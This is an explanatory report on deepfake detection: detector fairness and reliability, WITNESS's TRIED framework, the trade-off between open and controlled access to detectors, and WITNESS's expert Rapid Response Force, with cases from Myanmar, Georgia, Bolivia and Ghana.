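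Fairness across skin tones got less attention in the DFDC results. Facebook said it had sought a diverse group of actors, but its June 2020 announcement gave no scores by skin tone. TranSpread's *Fairness or folly?* (2026), a press release about a contest on this problem, cites studies that found disproportionately high false-alarm rates for darker-skinned people. For WITNESS's partners, such an error could help an official dismiss genuine footage of abuse.

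In 2025, WITNESS published its own framework, *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025), which drew on cases from its service connecting journalists and human rights groups with forensic experts. In one case, the detectors failed because the video quality was poor. In another, they gave inconclusive results for a walkie-talkie recording from Sudan because its audio frequencies differed from those in their training data. In Mexico, journalists ran an original photo and a deepfake through several public detectors and got conflicting results, including one that labeled the original as manipulated.

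TRIED is a checklist for developers to assess a tool under six headings. Three of them (real-world performance, explainability and accessibility) match WITNESS's priorities from 2019. The others are fairness, durability and how well the tool fits with other ways of verifying footage. No single leaderboard can measure durability, which covers whether the developer keeps updating a detector and withdraws it when updates stop. But the checklist is better for finding a neglected problem than for showing which of two detectors makes fewer mistakes. Its acknowledgements include thanks to PAI's Steering Committee for feedback.

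The committee had no say in the DFDC's test set, but WITNESS has since helped to build a different one. *The Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS Benchmark for Deepfake Detection* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 50,000 generated images, videos and audio files, together with expert-annotated real cases from journalists and human rights defenders. The benchmark includes files designed to fool detectors, and its creators plan to update it as new generators appear. They don't allow developers to train on it, and they advise organisations buying a detector not to use it to evaluate commercial products. A newsroom choosing between two paid tools will therefore need its own test footage.

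## Who should have access to detectors if wide access weakens them?

Accessibility is one of WITNESS's three priorities, but the more accessible a detector becomes, the more easily forgers can evade it. Leibowicz and colleagues call this trade-off the detection dilemma.

A forger with access to a detector can test a fake before publishing it, alter it slightly and test it again. Without access, the forger has to publish the fake to find out whether anyone catches it. Leibowicz and colleagues give the example of a detector that is 99.9 per cent accurate, which a forger could beat by testing 1,000 variations on average. That figure holds if each variation has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of passing, which is probably too simple, since small changes to one video may get similar scores. On the same assumption, limiting the forger to 20 tests would cut the chance of success to about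 2 per cent. Secrecy does little to protect a poor detector. If it misses one fake in three, a forger needs three attempts on average and could publish all three.

Having a copy of the detector is even more useful. Developers often train a generator (the software that makes the fakes) against a second network that is trained to distinguish its output from real footage, and the generator improves until the second network can't tell them apart. A published detector can help with that training. Partnership on AI reported that one expert at its May 2020 workshops estimated that someone with unlimited access to a detector could take just a day to build a generator that fools it.

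### Five levels of exposure

A neural-network detector consists of a design and weights, the numbers the network learns in training. Its developers can publish both, publish only the design, or keep both private and let other people send in videos for checking. The table lists the five levels of exposure that Leibowicz and colleagues distinguish, from most to least exposed. It also gives the gains and losses at each level, based partly on their examples and partly on what a small newsroom could do at that level.

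| Level | What outsiders get | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published trained model | The working detector | Researchers, tool builders, and developers of new generators | People who rely on the detector, because determined forgers can learn to hide what it looks for |
| Open queries | Almost unlimited checks | Anyone with a browser, including patient forgers | The same people, once a forger finds a version that passes |
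| Published untrained model | The design without the weights | Laboratories with their own data and computing power, including hostile ones | Small newsrooms, which can't train it |
| Controlled service | A limited number of checks for approved users | Approved newsrooms and investigators | People whom the gatekeeper leaves out |
| Private use | Nothing | The owner | Everyone else who has to check footage |

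The paper illustrates these levels with invented characters. Researcher Roberta trains a new generator against every published detector and releases her code. Open Ophelia, a student who likes making silly videos, adds it to a free video editor. Neither means any harm, but Propagandist Paul, who runs 30 online groups, and Bully Bob, a teenager who torments his schoolmates, can then beat the detectors without understanding how. Only Nation-state Nancy, who has a staff of researchers and a secret budget, threatens a controlled service. She steals a reporter's password and uses it to test her fakes, but the company running the service notices the extra traffic and locks the account.

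The table also shows that a more exposed detector isn't necessarily more useful. An untrained model is more exposed than a controlled service, since anybody can read the design, but it is far less useful to a fact-checker, who can't train it as Nancy can. Moving from an untrained model to a controlled service could therefore help newsrooms while hindering most forgers, so the dilemma is less strict than its one-sentence version suggests.

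Even a private detector will do badly on kinds of fake that were missing from its training data. And if a platform removes or labels a video as soon as the detector flags it, the uploader learns that this version failed. Leibowicz and colleagues call this the strongest signal a defender can give. Delaying the response weakens the signal. A platform that only counts fakes for its own statistics gives no signal, but it doesn't warn anyone either. The explanations WITNESS wanted have a further drawback, because describing how a detector caught a fake gives the forger even more information.

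Leibowicz and colleagues thank Gregory for "extensive comments" on an earlier draft, and the Steering Committee for its input. They also consulted ten people, two of them experts in human rights and the global threats of synthetic media, in three one-hour workshops. WITNESS clearly contributed to the paper through Gregory, but the acknowledgement doesn't show which points came from him.

### What the contest did with its winners

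The DFDC's rules encouraged teams to make the best detectors public, because only teams that open-sourced their work could collect a share of the $1 million in prizes. Facebook was more protective of the training videos, which it initially gave only to researchers who had agreed to a licence and been accepted into the contest.

PAI's March 2020 report proposed that researchers immediately publish their papers and share detector code with trusted parties under a licence that was not open-source, but wait 6 to 12 months before releasing the code to the public, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary. In July 2020, PAI wrote that the Steering Committee had advocated this approach in its work on the DFDC.

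Facebook doesn't seem to have adopted the proposal. When it announced the results in June 2020, about ten weeks after the contest closed, it was already helping the winners release their code. It had arranged for universities to attack the models first, but it mentioned no waiting period and no early licences for trusted parties. WITNESS (2020) described the terms for sharing entries as part of the committee's remit, so this is a rare case in which the committee's public position differs from what happened. The committee may have argued unsuccessfully for the delay before Facebook announced the prize rule in December 2019, or worked out the proposal afterwards with later contests in mind.

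The delay would have given defenders a head start over people like Paul and Bob. It would have done less to stop Nancy, whose researchers could have rebuilt the models from the published papers. Code alone would have been little use to newsrooms without engineers, though PAI suggested offering detectors through a service that limited the number of requests.

### Gatekeepers and open tools

Leibowicz and colleagues conclude that the dilemma has no best solution, but they sketch a system of controlled access. A few trusted organisations would hold the strongest detectors. Civil society hubs, such as First Draft, would vet people in their networks and offer them weaker versions. The hubs would need funding to support these users. A hub that vetted people carelessly could lose its own access. If a video seemed likely to do enough harm, the hub could pass it to someone with a better detector.

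This arrangement makes sense if most forgers resemble Paul and Bob, who would never get an account. It also keeps the strongest detectors effective for longer, because each use gives an adversary another chance to learn from the result. PAI came to favour a similar approach through its May 2020 workshops with about 40 people from fields including journalism, human rights and media forensics. It found that platforms avoided sharing detectors widely because they feared attacks. PAI considered unauthorised access "a near certainty" for any tool in use worldwide, and proposed limiting requests to a rate that a human user might need, so that even an intruder could not automatically train a new generator against the service.

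Someone still has to decide who gets an account, and PAI suggested that a neutral third party such as itself could act as a clearinghouse. But many of PAI's members are technology companies, and a journalist investigating one of them might not consider PAI neutral. Workshop participants also didn't agree on which adversaries the restrictions were meant to stop. PAI wanted people from different regions to help define them, since a newsroom worried about its own government needs different safeguards from one worried about foreign propaganda.

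In early 2021 WITNESS and PAI discussed access to detectors with focus groups of 12 to 15 people. The participants were journalists, fact-checkers, activists and others who had attended WITNESS's earlier meetings on Brazil and Sub-Saharan Africa. The organisers presented controlled access through an intermediary as the default, and WITNESS reported that many participants leaned towards it. But participants also called for open tools, particularly for the most vulnerable and worst-funded groups. Their reasons included support for free software and, for some, a worry that commercial products would dominate.

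Participants were also wary of the intermediaries. A country's largest media company may look like the obvious hub to a funder abroad, while local activists distrust it because of its ties to government or business. The focus groups suggested, among others, the International Fact-Checking Network, Abraji (a Brazilian association of investigative journalists), First Draft and WITNESS itself. They wanted support for community organisations and trusted local leaders as well as professional fact-checkers. Because the organisers had presented controlled access as the default, these objections are stronger evidence than the general agreement with it.

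WITNESS concluded that access had to be both controlled and open. This is possible with different detectors, a weaker one open to everybody and a stronger one available only after vetting. A village organiser with no link to a recognised network would then get the one that forgers find easier to beat. WITNESS calls its wider aim "detection equity", meaning fair access worldwide to detectors that work in local conditions, along with the skills to use them. Leibowicz and colleagues warn that restrictions may work well in rich countries but, without money for hubs and training, could leave people in poorer ones with very little. They note that some might still prefer this to detectors that are useless everywhere.

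### The Myanmar video

In March 2021, weeks after Myanmar's military coup, a video appeared in which a detained politician described giving gold and cash to Aung San Suu Kyi, the country's deposed leader. His face and voice seemed distorted, and many people in Myanmar suspected a deepfake. Some ran the video through a free online detector, which classified it as fake with more than 90 per cent certainty.

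WITNESS judged that the video of the politician probably wasn't a deepfake. The people using the detector didn't know how it worked or what conditions it needed, and they had no expert to ask. Low-quality footage can make a detector give the wrong result, as the clip from Johannesburg showed, so a high score on a visibly distorted video called for particular caution. A verdict of "not a deepfake" would not have settled the political question either, because a detector can't show whether someone is speaking freely, and the politician was a prisoner of the government that used his statement against Aung San Suu Kyi.

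The false alarm gave people who already distrusted the military a precise-looking number to support a claim that was probably wrong. Mistaken accusations like this also make it easier to dismiss real footage later. WITNESS concluded that open tools without support or context are "more dangerous than useful".

That is a stronger argument for training than for restricting access. An approved journalist who ran the same video through a password-protected copy of the detector would have gotten the same high score. The journalist would have needed to know that the video's quality made the score unreliable, or to be able to call someone who did. Such training was scarce. PAI noted in July 2020 that an online course on deepfakes from Reuters and Facebook, available in 16 languages, taught ordinary verification but not how to interpret a detector's probabilities. WITNESS wanted a standing group of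 forensic experts who could quickly take on contested cases of high public interest, and it cited Myanmar as an example.

### Sharing experts instead of detectors

In March 2023 WITNESS launched its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, whose cases later informed TRIED. Its specialists run detectors on suspicious media that people send in, examine the media themselves and explain their findings. WITNESS's *Deepfake Rapid Response Force* lists a lack of access to forensic experts, unreliable detectors and hard-to-interpret results as the problems behind the project.

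The Force partly avoids the detection dilemma because the people who ask for help get an analysis without needing access to the detector. A forger can still learn something from a published explanation, but can't submit a thousand variations of a video. The drawback is that every case takes up some of the experts' time.

The Force has worked on election cases in countries including Ghana, India, Georgia, Bolivia, Mexico, the Philippines, Indonesia and the United States. In a May 2026 comment to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, WITNESS (2026) said that about a third of the cases it received were authentic media falsely labelled as AI-generated. In Ghana, for example, a vice-presidential candidate claimed that a genuine recording of his own campaign speech was doctored. Many people who ask for help therefore need to show that something is real, which is harder than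 finding signs of a fake.

Wojciak and anlen (2025), in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, describe a false alarm from Georgia that resembles the one in Myanmar. A detector flagged a video that was evidence in a legal case against protesters. This time, experts examined the video and traced the flag to blurring and a red circle drawn around a detail, which they explained was ordinary editing and not an attempt to deceive. In a Bolivian case, the Force had received only a recording of a leaked recording of former president Evo Morales, played on another device. A native Spanish linguist studied the speech rhythms and grammar and helped confirm that the leaked recording was authentic.

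Experts could not resolve every case. A video seemed to show the Russian politician Vladimir Medinsky making an obscene gesture during peace talks with Ukraine, but its resolution was too low for a conclusive result. Many detectors look for altered faces, so they are of little use on footage of an explosion. Audio was the most common type of AI manipulation and the hardest to check, especially in languages or dialects missing from the training data, such as Khmer and Libyan Arabic. The experts often didn't know the local language, so they relied on the detectors' output and had no good way to spot its mistakes. Some also chose not to watch an extremely graphic video that a human rights group had sent in. Several detectors agreed about that video, but they might not agree about others.

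Advanced detectors failed to give a reliable result in 36 per cent of the cases WITNESS analysed for an earlier summary. These figures don't describe online media in general, because the Force takes some of the hardest cases and people send it material they already doubt. Neither WITNESS's 2026 comment nor Wojciak and anlen's article gives a total number of cases, so it is hard to tell how reliable the percentages are. The evidence also comes from WITNESS and its staff. The individual cases are specific enough to show that experts can correct a detector, but they don't show how often the experts are wrong or how many requests arrive too late to help.

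Capacity is an obvious limit. *Expression of interest*, which invited new members to apply and promised a reply in early 2024, made any expansion depend on resources and on how much work WITNESS's partners could take on. The Force also makes WITNESS one of the intermediaries that the 2021 focus groups discussed. A fact-checker who trusts WITNESS and can reach it is much better off than the people in Myanmar were, but a community group outside these networks may still have only a free detector.

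WITNESS has begun to adapt the model to a single country. On 24 September 2026 it announced its first regional Force, in Brazil, with local fact-checkers and forensic experts, according to WITNESS's *News and Events*. This should help with the language problem and spread some of the work. Earlier that year the Brazilian fact-checking organisation Aos Fatos had found at least 50 TikTok videos of invented voters talking about two presidential candidates, which together had millions of views. The election was in October, so the Force had weeks at most before people voted.
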